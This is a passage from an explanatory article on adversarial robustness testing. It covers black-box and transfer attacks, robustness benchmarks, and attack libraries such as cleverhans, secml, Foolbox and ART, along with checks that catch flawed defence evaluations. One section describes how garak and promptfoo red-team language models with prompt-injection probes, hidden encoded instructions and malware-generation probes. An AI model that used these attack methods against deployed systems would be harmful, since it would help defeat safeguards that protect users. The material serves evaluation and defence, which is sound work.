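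The two directions from the SPSA example both lead to an approval, so their average is (1, 0, 0). With scores, they gave (2, −1.5, 1.5). The labels don't show that one direction raised the score seven times as fast as the other, so the information about debt and time in the job cancels out. The estimate still helps. If the tester lowers income by another 0.1 and then searches back towards the original, the new boundary point is about (0.444, 0.489, 0.2), only 0.179 away.

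An attack on an image classifier repeats this cycle many times. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports thousands of queries per adversarial example, compared with dozens for the strongest score-based attacks. Zheng and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one. They set the higher limit because most targeted attacks would not have produced any adversarial examples within 10,000 queries.

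A label-only attack starts with a misclassified input, and each further query may bring that input closer to the original. A benchmark's success rate at 10,000 queries is therefore the share of images for which the distance had fallen below epsilon by then. A plot of distance against queries is more informative than a single success rate because it shows whether the attack had stalled or was still improving when it reached the query limit.

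### Attacks prepared on a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on a surrogate model and then tries them on the target. This takes one query per example, or none if the attacker doesn't check the result.

Its weakness is that the surrogate may differ from the target enough to make the attack fail. Suppose a rival's surrogate for the lender's model is 1.5a − 1.2b − 0.3c, which wrongly counts a long time in the job against the applicant. The applicant's score on the surrogate is 0.36. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.15 moves the application to (0.45, 0.55, 0.35), which lowers the surrogate's score to −0.09, a refusal. On the lender's real model, the same application scores 0.025 and is still approved. Because of the one wrong sign, the attack needs an epsilon of 0.16 instead of 0.114 to get a refusal from the lender's model.

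*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) shows the same failure in a simplified demonstration with 100 samples, where a transfer attack fooled the target in only 29% of runs.

Running the attack for longer on the surrogate doesn't necessarily help, because the example may depend on quirks that only the surrogate has. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, most transfer attacks stopped improving after about 50 steps. Several that use momentum worked best at 10 steps and then got worse. To make examples transfer better, some attacks resize or otherwise transform the image at each step, so that the change has to work on many versions of it. Others disrupt the network's internal features instead of its final output, or attack several surrogates at once.

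How well an attack transfers depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. Zheng and colleagues tested every pairing of surrogate and target among 12 ImageNet models from four architecture families. Adversarial examples transferred well between models of the same family. Results varied between families, and similarity of design predicted transfer poorly. For example, transfer was high between ConvNeXt and Swin, although ConvNeXt relies on convolution and Swin on attention. Transfer was extremely low between normally trained and adversarially trained models.

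A developer who tests an adversarially trained model with a normally trained surrogate will therefore get a reassuring result that is only weak evidence of the model's robustness. Using another adversarially trained model, or an earlier version of the same product, as the surrogate makes the test much harder.

A surrogate can save an attacker many queries, even if queries do little to improve a strong transfer attack. Zheng and colleagues found that the best score-based attacks were clearly those guided by a surrogate, and some fooled the model on every image with fewer queries than their rivals. In *TransferBench*, Brau et al. (2025) used 17 settings to test attacks that combine several surrogates. They found that refining the examples with queries brought "little to no benefit" and that existing methods failed in the more difficult settings. The two results may be compatible, because Zheng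 and colleagues compared surrogate-guided attacks with attacks that relied on queries alone, while Brau et al. compared them with transfer attacks that used no queries for refinement.

### BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench covers 59 attacks: 16 score-based, 13 label-only and 30 transfer attacks. Before it, people comparing black-box attacks had to rely on papers that used different models, datasets and budgets. Zheng and colleagues ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, each testing one attack against one target model in one setting. The main settings combine targeted or untargeted attacks with an L2 or L-infinity budget.

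The code breaks every query attack into the same four blocks, which pick a starting point, query the target, propose a change and decide whether to accept it. A researcher can build a new attack by replacing one block. The benchmark reports the success rate along with the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

Most general-purpose libraries include far fewer black-box attacks. Zheng and colleagues count 12 white-box attacks and one black-box attack in cleverhans, 26 and 10 in ART, and 8 and 11 in Foolbox. secml takes its attacks from cleverhans and Foolbox.

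Success rates depend heavily on the perturbation budget, epsilon. With an L-infinity budget of 1/255, the best score-based attack succeeded on 31% of images. At 32/255, the weakest succeeded on 79% and all the others on 100%. A success rate reported without epsilon is nearly meaningless, and a large epsilon makes weak and strong attacks look alike.

The newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, generally took more queries to fool than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19, and attacks on them succeeded less often. The paper attributes this to smoother boundaries between classes. White-box attacks still succeeded against every architecture tested, so a model that takes many queries to fool can still have close to zero robust accuracy.

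Adversarial training lowered the attacks' success rates without much changing the number of queries they needed. Adding random noise to each input mostly made attacks need more queries, and an attacker with enough queries still succeeded nearly as often as without the noise. A developer who reports only the success rate under a low query limit could therefore mistake the effect of the noise for robustness.

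The result also depends on which attack is used. In targeted tests against defended ImageNet models, two label-only attacks, SFA and RayS, succeeded on more than 70% of images, while OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. A developer who tried only OPT or Sign-OPT might conclude that the model was safe.

### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

Sometimes a model withstands gradient attacks but fails against an attack that uses less information. Suppose the lender rounds every feature to the nearest 0.05 before computing the score. Tiny changes now have no effect, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. FGSM and BIM use the sign of the slope, which is also zero, so they leave the applicant at (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and the model appears robust in both tests.

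SPSA with h = 0.01 fails too, because all four probes round back to the starting point. With h = 0.05, the two slopes are 3.5 and 0.5, as they were without rounding. The tester moves the application to (0.45, 0.55, 0.05), the score falls to −0.125 and the model rejects it. Papernot and colleagues recommend SPSA for cases like this, where a model has no gradient or its gradient does not point in a useful direction. Square Attack is also unaffected because it never uses the gradient, which is partly why AutoAttack includes it.

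Rounding left the lender's model just as easy to fool and only hid the gradient, a problem known as gradient masking. Anyone with white-box access can also run every black-box attack, so the best white-box attack must be at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a black-box attack finds errors that a gradient attack missed, the gradient attack was a poor test of that model. But a black-box attack that finds nothing new doesn't show that the gradient attack was a good test, because the black-box attack may have run out of queries.

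### What changes for language models

Text has no equivalent of moving a pixel by 8/255. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it, so no norm reliably separates small changes from large ones. For many attacks, the size of the change also doesn't matter. Someone trying to make a chatbot reveal private data doesn't need to keep the prompt close to an innocent one. Testers therefore usually drop the limit on the size of the change and allow any input.

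The results are also harder to judge, because a language model returns free text rather than a label that is either right or wrong. A test may produce thousands of responses, so a second program, called the judge, has to flag the failures. Testers report the attack success rate, which is the share of responses flagged. This rate depends on the prompts and the judge, so two models' results are comparable only if they were tested with the same prompts and judge.

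What counts as a failure also depends on the product. A security company may want its assistant to explain how a piece of malware works, while a bank would not want its customer-service chatbot to do so.

### How garak runs a test

The scanner garak sends a language model large numbers of adversarial prompts and checks the responses. Nvidia maintains it, and version 0.17.0 came out in September 2026. The paper *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) compares the tool to a network scanner, which sends packets to machines and analyses the replies.

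Garak can test anything that takes text and returns text, including a model on the tester's own machine, a commercial service or a whole chatbot with its filters. A component called a generator connects garak to the target. The prompts come from probes, and each probe tests for one kind of weakness. Some test for prompt injection, including instructions hidden by unusual character encodings. Others check whether the model will write malware, repeat its training data or recommend nonexistent software packages, whose names an attacker could register. Optional components called buffs alter the prompts before garak sends them, for example by paraphrasing them or translating them into another language and back.

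Detectors then examine the responses. By default, garak runs the probes one at a time, and each probe specifies which detectors to apply to its results. A harness manages this process, and an evaluator turns the detectors' results into scores. Garak logs every prompt and response, keeps a separate "hit log" of apparent failures, and produces a summary that lists the most successful probes first.

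Many probes send a fixed list of prompts, which makes models easy to compare but also lets a developer train a model to refuse those particular prompts. Garak therefore includes some probes that adapt. In one, a second language model converses with the target and adjusts its approach based on the replies. Other probes use published methods to generate new attack strings. Derczynski and colleagues note that these strings, like other transfer attacks, often work on models other than the one used to produce them.

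A raw pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the prompts were, so garak also compares the target with a reference group of recent models of various sizes and providers. It reports the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. A model can have a good z-score despite a poor pass rate if the probe defeats nearly every model in the group.

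Promptfoo, another open-source tool, has a similar structure but tailors its tests to the application. Its plugins use a description of the application to generate test inputs for a chosen type of risk, and its graders, often language models, judge the responses. Inputs tailored to a bank's chatbot may find problems that a general list would miss, but they make it harder to compare that chatbot with another product. According to *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*, investor research by Sacra, free scanners such as garak force Promptfoo to earn its money from team workflows, dashboards and continuous monitoring.

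### How often the judge is wrong

The simplest detectors search for particular words, such as a phrase that a model tends to produce when an attack has worked. They are fast and predictable, but they miss any failure that is worded differently. For toxicity, misleading claims and other failures without a telltale phrase, garak uses trained classifiers, which also make errors.

garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the project measures those errors on responses with known labels. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. The project ranks detectors by a combination of the two:

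F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A detector with an F1 above 0.8 gets the top grade, "excellent", but can still produce large errors in the measured attack success rate. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 responses are real failures. A detector with 95% precision and 70% recall flags 74 responses, and one with 70% precision and 95% recall flags 136. Both have an F1 of 0.81, but the measured success rate is 7.4% with the first and 13.6% with the second, when the true rate is 10%.

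Some detectors have no F1 score yet. The labels come partly from people and partly from language models, so if the labelling models miss the same cases as a detector, its score will be too high.

Even an accurate measure of a detector's performance may not carry over to a model that rarely fails. Suppose half of the labelled responses are failures, and a detector judges 90% of both the failures and the acceptable responses correctly, giving it an F1 of 0.9. The developer then runs it on a well-protected model that fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts. The detector flags 18 of the real failures along with 98 acceptable responses, so the reported success rate is 11.6% instead of 2%. The developer can find the false alarms by reading the 116 responses in the hit log, but the two missed failures are harder to find because they are among the 884 responses that passed.

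## How the libraries are built and which are still maintained

A model can do well in an attack test either because it is robust or because the attack is badly coded. Papernot and colleagues argue that published results are comparable only if everyone runs the same attack code, and they built cleverhans to supply this standard code, known as a reference implementation.

Small differences in code can reverse a result. For example, at an epsilon of 0.15, FGSM changes the loan applicant's approval to a refusal only if the code includes the sign function, which the cleverhans report leaves out of its formula. Two labs could both report "FGSM, epsilon 0.15" for this model and disagree about whether it withstood the attack.

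High accuracy in a cleverhans benchmark doesn't mean a model is robust, although Papernot and colleagues say it does. Shared code makes two models' results comparable, but a weak attack makes both look robust. Their sample sentence for a results section reports 97.9% accuracy under FGSM alone, which is a poor test of a deep network.

### cleverhans

CleverHans is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. The CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto now maintains the library, taking over from Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot.

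The code has two main parts. The Model class wraps the developer's model in a small, fixed interface. The Attack class gives all attacks a common interface, in which each takes a model and an input and returns an adversarial example. A tester can therefore replace FGSM with C&W without rewriting the rest of the test, although each attack has its own settings. Developers can use the same attack code for adversarial training.

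Papernot and colleagues ask users to report the version of cleverhans, the attacks they ran and the value of every setting. The library supplies no test data, so users also have to describe how they prepared their inputs and what kind of model they tested. Anyone comparing a new model with a published result should run the version of cleverhans that produced the older result.

Version numbers have the form MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH. In most software, the major number rises when an interface change could break other people's programs. Papernot and colleagues apply the same rule to benchmark results. If a bug fix changes a result that someone might have published, the next release gets a new major number. Results from versions 2.0 and 2.1 should be comparable, but results from 2.1 and 3.0 may not be. Ordinary interface changes also raise the major number, so users have to check the release notes to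 find out whether older results still hold.

Early versions of CleverHans ran on TensorFlow, Google's framework for building neural networks. According to the release note on GitHub, version 4.0.0 supports JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow 2, and drops TensorFlow 1. Each framework's code is in its own directory, so an attack may have up to three reference implementations. A benchmark report should therefore name the framework as well as the version.

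### secml

secml, the University of Cagliari's library, covers a wider range of models. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *secml*, point out that other popular libraries attacked almost only deep neural networks. The Cagliari library also attacks support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap, and random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. It includes poisoning attacks as well. The group worked on the project for more than five years before publishing the code in August 2019.

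secml's main design idea is to separate the attack problem from the method of solving it. For the lender's linear model, s = 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.5, the problem might be to make s as low as possible without moving any feature by more than 0.15. A gradient-based solver reads the slopes 2, −1 and 0.5 from the model and moves each feature accordingly. A gradient-free solver tries different applications and compares the scores that come back. The tester can turn a white-box test into a black-box one by changing the solver and leaving the problem alone. In cleverhans, according to Melis and colleagues, the tester would have to define the whole problem again.

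This works only if the model returns scores. If the lender's website shows only "approve" or "refuse", the tester has no score to lower and must also change the problem, for example to finding the closest refused application.

The Cagliari group worked out gradients by hand for classifiers from scikit-learn, a popular Python library of mostly simpler models, and added them to secml. secml can also compute a gradient through several processing steps. Suppose the lender divides an income in dollars by 200,000 to get a. The slope of the score is 2 with respect to a, so it is 2/200,000, or 0.00001, per dollar. The tester can then attack the application as the customer fills it in, instead of the scaled numbers the model receives.

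Melis and colleagues demonstrate the library on a photograph of a race car. The target was ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and the attacks had to make it answer "tiger". They ran three attacks for 50 steps each:

- C&W, with code from cleverhans, made a change with an L2 norm of 1.87.
- secml's own PGD had a limit of the same size.
- A second version of PGD could change only the pixels of the car's licence plate, but by any amount.

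All three attacks succeeded. A change of 1.87, if spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values of an ImageNet picture, would change each value by little more than one level out of 255. The cleverhans attack was written for TensorFlow and the classifier for PyTorch, so the demonstration also showed that secml could connect the two. But it used only one photograph, so it can't show how often the attacks succeed.

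secml also helps testers find out whether an attack ran properly. It records the loss at each step and counts how often the attack queried the model or computed a gradient. If the loss is still falling at the last step, the attack probably needed more steps, and a failure would be weak evidence of robustness. For the licence-plate attack, secml also marked the pixels that contributed most to the answer "tiger", and most of them lay around the plate. On an image that someone else had altered, such a map could reveal the tampering.

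### Foolbox

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, measure robustness by the smallest change that fools the model, averaged over the test inputs:

R is the average of ρ(x) over all inputs x, where ρ(x) is the smallest distance d(x, x + δ) for which the model gets x + δ wrong.

Here d is the chosen distance measure. Nobody can find the true minimum for a deep network, so Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful change for each input. Like measured robust accuracy, the result may overstate a model's robustness but cannot understate it.

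The average can also mislead. Suppose the smallest changes for three applicants are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40 on one model, and 0.12 for all three on another. The first model looks more robust because its average is higher, 0.14 against 0.12. But an attacker with a budget of 0.10 could fool the first model on two of the three applicants and the second on none. Developers should therefore keep the individual distances.

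The attacks in the original 2017 version of Foolbox adjusted their own settings to find the smallest change that fools the model. For the lender's applicant, Foolbox would return a step of about 0.114, while running FGSM in cleverhans with an epsilon of 0.15 shows only that the attack succeeds at that size.

The tester can also choose what counts as a successful attack. The default is any wrong label, but it can be a particular wrong label, the correct label dropping out of the model's top few predictions, or a probability falling below a threshold. The lender might want to know how easily someone could push an approved applicant's probability below 0.55, even if the approval stands.

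Another feature combines one model's answers with another model's gradient. This is useful against the version of the lender's model that rounds every input to the nearest 0.05, which hides its gradient. The tester can take the gradient from the version without rounding and the answers from the version with it. FGSM then moves the application to (0.45, 0.55, 0.05), which rounding leaves unchanged, and gets a refusal. The same feature runs a transfer attack when the gradient comes from a surrogate model.

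Rauber and colleagues listed three improvements in Foolbox over cleverhans: support for more frameworks, more than 15 attacks with a consistent interface, and a choice of success criteria. Foolbox also has a different rule for version numbers. A change that affects benchmark results may raise only the minor number, so results are comparable only if both the major and minor numbers match. Someone used to cleverhans's rule could easily make an invalid comparison between Foolbox results.

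The developers rewrote Foolbox from scratch for version 3, which they described in a journal article in September 2020. It runs directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX from a single codebase, unlike cleverhans, which has separate implementations. It is also much faster than earlier versions and can test a batch of inputs at several values of epsilon in one call.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

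IBM uploaded the first version of ART in April 2018. At first it supported only neural networks. Version 1.0, released around autumn 2019, added support for all of scikit-learn's classifiers and for tables as input, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. IBM Research's 2020 article *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* explains that this was mainly for business users, whose data often comes in tables.

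To use ART, a developer first wraps the model in an estimator, an object that gives the attacks a standard way to get predictions and, where the model allows it, gradients. One estimator needs only a function that returns predictions, so the model can run on a remote service. Others handle object detectors, which locate things in pictures, and speech recognition systems.

Many of ART's attacks use NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and run with any framework. Starting with version 1.3.0, the developers also added framework-specific versions of some attacks. According to the release notes on PyUp, the TensorFlow version of one attack computes more accurate gradients than the NumPy version. The same attack in the same release of ART can therefore be stronger on one framework than on another, although a reference implementation should prevent such differences.

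ART is also the largest of the four libraries. Cankurt, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* (2026), counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences. The defences include adversarial training, filters that clean inputs, and detectors for suspicious inputs. A developer can add a defence and rerun the same attack to see whether the defence helped.

A library that includes several kinds of attack is useful because attackers can combine them. A 2020 presentation for LF AI, the Linux Foundation's AI group, gives the example of extracting a model and then running white-box evasion attacks on the copy.

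### When the other attacks arrived

The package description *Adversarial Robustness 360 Toolbox (ART) v1.0* lists 18 kinds of evasion attack and one poisoning attack, but no extraction, inversion or membership inference attacks. ART included all three within about a year.

ART first added model extraction, in version 1.1.0, with two attacks and several defences. NewReleases' *ART 1.1.0*, a copy of the release notes, gives only an approximate age, which puts the release between autumn 2019 and spring 2020. Version 1.3.0 added model inversion and attribute inference, in which the attacker knows some of a person's features and uses the model to work out another, such as their salary. Version 1.4.0 added membership inference, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.4.0*. IBM announced that version after donating ART to the Linux Foundation in summer 2020, and the library's presentation to LF AI that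 October covered all these threats.

Siva Kumar and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in early 2020, left tests for model stealing, inversion and membership inference to future research. They were right at the time about inversion and membership inference, but may already have been slightly out of date on model stealing, depending on when ART 1.1.0 came out. By the end of 2020, ART had at least one test for each of the three. Bitton and colleagues described the libraries in 2021 as "focusing solely" on adversarial examples, but by then ART also had these other tests, and secml had included poisoning since 2019.

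But ART can't run all of its tests on every model. One of its first two extraction attacks works only on neural networks with two dense layers and one particular activation function. NIST's *Resources*, a directory from the US standards institute, lists ART's black-box membership and attribute inference attacks for decision trees and neural networks. It lists ART's model inversion attack only for neural networks, and only with white-box access. Going by that list, a lender that uses decision trees could use ART to test for membership inference but not for model inversion.

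Development has also been uneven since then. Version 1.5.1 let two extraction attacks learn from a model's probabilities instead of only its labels, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.5.1*. If a service displays these probabilities, a test using labels alone could understate how easily someone could copy the model. The notes for versions 1.13.0 to 1.17.1 in GitHub's *Releases* list several additions for membership and attribute inference, including a membership test that works without knowing the correct labels, but no new extraction or inversion attacks.

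### Which libraries still get updates

ART has the most recent confirmed activity of the four. The table's description of secml comes from its 2019 paper and doesn't include later release dates. The Cagliari group has since developed SecML-Torch, a separate library for PyTorch models.

| | cleverhans | secml | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Mostly white-box | White-box and black-box | White-box and black-box | White-box and black-box |
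| Models | Neural networks | Neural networks, support vector machines, random forests and others | Neural networks | Neural networks, decision trees, support vector machines and many others |
| Frameworks | JAX, PyTorch, TensorFlow 2 | PyTorch, scikit-learn | JAX, PyTorch, TensorFlow | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, GPy |
| Evasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
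| Model extraction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model inversion | No | No | No | Yes, for some models |
| Membership inference | No | No | No | Yes, for some models |
| Latest release | 4.0.0 (probably 2021) | – | 3.x | 1.20.1 (July 2025) |
| Last code change | Around mid-2024 | – | 2024 or early 2025 | December 2025 |

The dates for cleverhans and Foolbox are estimates from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Its *CleverHans* page dates the last change to almost two years before spring 2026 and shows no commits (saved code changes) in the most recent year it covers. The developers still promise "continual development" in the project's description, but the versions they list as tested, Python 3.6 and PyTorch 1.7, are several years old. The Ecosyste.ms page *Foolbox Native* also shows no commits in its latest year. Foolbox's developers test with PyTorch 1.10.1 but expect newer versions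 to work.

People still use cleverhans and Foolbox. The index counted about 1,700 downloads of cleverhans and 4,300 of Foolbox in a month, compared with about 27,700 for ART on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. Some of these downloads are automated, so the number of people is smaller than the counts.

An inactive library can still be useful. Someone reproducing a benchmark from 2021, for example, may prefer code that hasn't changed since then. But it is a worse choice for testing a new model, because it lacks attacks published after its development stopped, and a future version of PyTorch or TensorFlow may break it.

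Activity on ART itself has slowed. Version 1.20.1, from 7 July 2025, was still the newest release in June 2026. OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* page, which its operators checked that month, dates the last code change to 12 December 2025. The Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page rates the project "Active" and credits it with regular releases, which seems inconsistent with those dates. It also reports slow development, three maintainers who can approve changes, and a typical response time of 30 days.

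Much of the remaining work is routine upkeep. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats*, bots submitted 101 of the 135 changes proposed in the year to about July 2025. On projects like this, bots mostly propose updates to other software the library depends on. People were still adding features, though. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, that version added support for newer models in YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and dropped support for TensorFlow 1 and the older framework MXNet.

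The slow pace matters more when someone finds a security hole in the library itself. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists a flaw in ART, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that affects every version up to 1.20.1. The flaw is in an add-on that runs robustness tests on Kubeflow, a platform for machine-learning jobs. The add-on loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code on the tester's machine. Developers who use ART without the add-on are not affected, but anyone who uses the add-on to check models from strangers is exposed.

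## When a passed test means little

A failed attack shows that a model is robust only if the attack was a good one. Its code must be correct, its search must run until it stops improving, the gradients it follows must point in a useful direction, and it must account for any defence around the model. Even then, the result covers only attacks of that kind within the tested budget.

More than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples turned out not to work, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) counts 13 defences, all published after the best-known testing guidelines, whose developers still overestimated their robustness. The paper describes six ways a gradient attack can fail on a model that isn't robust. Each has an automatic warning sign, called an indicator, and a remedy.

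| What goes wrong | Indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or missing | Computing it returns zero or an error | Use a simple stand-in for the part that blocks it |
| The gradient is noisy | The loss differs a lot between nearly identical inputs | Average over many nearby inputs |
| The code discards a success | An earlier point fooled the model, but the final one doesn't | Return the best point |
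| The attack stops too early | The loss was still improving in the last steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores the defence | The result fools a stand-in without the defence, but not the real model | Include the defence in the attack |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

### Code that throws away a success

BIM and PGD move to a new point at every step, and the last point isn't always the best. The lender's model with the extra term 4 × max(0, b − 0.5) is an example. With an epsilon of 0.15 and steps of 0.07, the third step of BIM reaches (0.45, 0.47, 0.05). The score there is −0.045, so the model refuses the application. The fourth step raises debt to 0.54, where the score is 0.045 and the model approves again. After that, debt alternates between 0.47 and 0.54. If the code returns only the last point, a five-step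 attack succeeds and a six-step attack fails.

Pintor and colleagues were the first to describe this flaw, which they found in the PGD code of cleverhans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6, another PyTorch library. When they repeated the original test of one defence, PGD had found and discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images. An attack on a Windows malware detector did the same for 12% of files. But the indicator did not detect the flaw in tests of an ordinary image classifier or an adversarially trained one, so the flaw probably matters most when the loss is jagged.

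If AutoAttack finds no adversarial example, it returns the original input. In a transfer attack, the tester then sends the target an unaltered image, even though an altered image that failed to fool the surrogate might have fooled the target.

At least two of the four libraries still have the flaw. The current source code of Torchattacks returns only PGD's final point, although the same library's APGD code keeps successful points from earlier steps. Version 4.0.0 of cleverhans, which is still the newest release, also has the flaw. It is less clear whether ART and Foolbox do. Foolbox's documentation lists PGD settings for the step size, the number of steps and the random start but none for keeping the best point, though a fix wouldn't necessarily need a setting. Testers can avoid the flaw by wrapping the attack in a few lines of code that check every point it visits and save the best one.

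### Searches that stop early or get stuck

An attack with correct code can still fail because it takes too few steps. On the lender's original linear model, ten steps of 0.01 lower the applicant's score from 0.4 to 0.05, and the approval stands. Two more steps would lower the score to −0.02 and reverse the approval, while changing the input by at most 0.12, which is within an epsilon of 0.15.

To catch this, Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far and compute

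D = (improvement in the last k steps) / (improvement over the whole run).

The indicator uses k = 10 and flags the attack if D is at least 1%. A run of only ten steps therefore always triggers it unless the loss didn't improve at all. This is reasonable, because ten steps are rarely enough to show that a search has finished.

One defence, a group of networks trained to differ from each other, passed a test that used ten PGD steps of 0.003 each. Those steps can change a colour value by at most 0.030, so an attack starting from the original image could not reach the allowed limit of 0.031.

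Default settings can cause milder versions of this problem. Torchattacks runs PGD for ten steps by default. Foolbox takes 40 steps under the L-infinity norm, each one-thirtieth of epsilon, so a feature can move by at most 1.33 times epsilon. The allowed range is twice epsilon wide, so a feature whose random start is near one edge can't reach the other. SecML-Torch's *PGD Attack with TensorBoard Tracking* shows testers how to record values such as each input's loss at every step, as secml also does.

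Extra steps won't help an attack that is stuck in a flat region, where no small move changes the loss. The simplest check is to remove the limit on the change. Some change is then certain to produce a wrong answer, because the attack could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, or the loan application into (0, 1, 0), which scores −1.5. If the attack still fails, its search is faulty.

Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six published robust models, five of them listed on RobustBench, using ten images per model. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and on all ten for one model. They conclude that the robustness results for all six are unreliable. But they don't present a stronger attack on any of them, so this check doesn't show how far the published figures are off, if at all.

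### Gradients that point nowhere useful

When something masks the gradient, as rounding does in the lender's model, the usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the model normally to get its outputs, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. With this gradient, FGSM finds an input that the model refuses.

Defensive distillation masked the gradient by accident. The method trains a network to give such extreme probabilities that the gradient of the usual loss becomes too small for the computer to represent, so PGD could not move from its starting point. The remedy was to attack the raw scores directly, skipping the final step that turns them into probabilities.

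In other models the gradient exists but is misleading. Suppose the lender's score includes a ripple, 0.02 × sin(1000a), where a is income. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.02, but it is so steep that at a = 0.6 the slope for income is about −18 instead of 2. FGSM then raises income when it should lower it. The application ends up at (0.75, 0.55, 0.05) with a score of 0.49, safer than before.

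Averaging the slope over incomes from 0.55 to 0.65 removes the ripple. The average is about 2.1, close to the true trend, so FGSM works again. This technique, called expectation over transformation (EoT), also works on defences that add randomness to each prediction. For those, the attack averages over many random draws.

The indicator for noisy gradients compares the loss L₀ at an input with the losses L₁ to Lₛ at s random points very close to it:

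V = the smaller of 1 and (1/s) · Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ)/L₀|.

Pintor and colleagues used 100 points within a distance of 0.001 and flagged any V of 10% or more. Two defences with noisy gradients averaged 41% and 100%, and no other model they checked averaged more than about 3%. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated the two groups. However, the paper set its thresholds on the same models it used to demonstrate the indicators, so the thresholds may work less well on other models.

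This indicator would not detect the problem in the rippled loan model. The ripple changes the loss near the example applicant by less than 2%, but it reverses the direction of the attack. The attack depends on the slope of the loss, whereas V measures how much the loss varies. Comparing the gradients at a few neighbouring points would reveal the problem.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

Many defences add something to an existing model, such as a filter that cleans each image or a detector that rejects suspicious ones. An attack that doesn't account for the addition is a transfer attack, with the undefended model as the surrogate. An adaptive attack is one the tester designs against the specific defence.

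One team protected an image classifier by compressing every picture as a JPEG file, which blurs fine detail. They could not compute a gradient through the compression, so they attacked the undefended classifier and tried the resulting images on the defended one, where most failed. They had used DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, so even a small disturbance can move its examples back to the correct side. Pintor and colleagues used BPDA to attack through the compression, and replaced DeepFool with PGD, which keeps going towards a more confident wrong answer.

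The indicator for this failure counts the examples that fool the surrogate but not the real model. It is easy to compute, but fixing the failure is hard to automate because someone has to work out what the defence does and write a loss function that includes it.

Some attackers will find out about a defence, and one that works only while it stays secret may then fail suddenly. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested filters for AI agents that read web-shop pages. JPEG compression and added noise helped against an attacker who didn't know about them, but most of that protection disappeared once the attack took them into account. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) found the same pattern in models that convert medical images into codes. The defences did better in ordinary tests, but the improvement came from masked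 gradients.

### Seven defences tested again

Pintor and colleagues applied their checks to seven published defences in a fixed order. They first checked for missing and noisy gradients on ten inputs, because attacking the full set would be pointless until they had fixed those problems. Then they ran the attack and checked for discarded successes, early stopping and signs that it ignored the defence. If the attack still failed, they tried it with no limit on how much it could change the input.

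The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images per defence. The middle column is the better result from two standard versions of APGD that use different losses.

| Defence | Original test | APGD, better of two | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all (keeps only the largest outputs of each layer) | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
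| Group of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector that checks how answers change near the input | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (an added "reject" class) | 75% | 2% | 3% |

These drops are far too large to be chance, even with only 100 images. But they don't show how often published defences fail, because Pintor and colleagues deliberately chose defences with flawed tests. Earlier work had broken six of them. The exception, deep neural rejection, came partly from the same researchers, who were the first to show that its test was wrong.

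For comparison, an adversarially trained model kept 48% accuracy under PGD and triggered none of the indicators. This is some evidence that the checks don't flag every defence.

A strong standard attack would have exposed most of these problems, but JPEG compression still looked fairly robust under APGD. The choice of loss also mattered. On the detector in the fifth row, APGD left 3% accuracy with one loss and 68% with the other, so a tester who ran only the second would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness.

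RobustBench has a simpler alarm that flags a model if Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. Both this alarm and the six indicators can miss a flawed test. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

### Security evaluation curves

A plot of robust accuracy against epsilon, called a security evaluation curve, is another check on the attack. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and a better attack makes it fall sooner. It should reach zero when epsilon is large enough for the attack to replace the input entirely, so if it levels off above zero, the attack is probably flawed.

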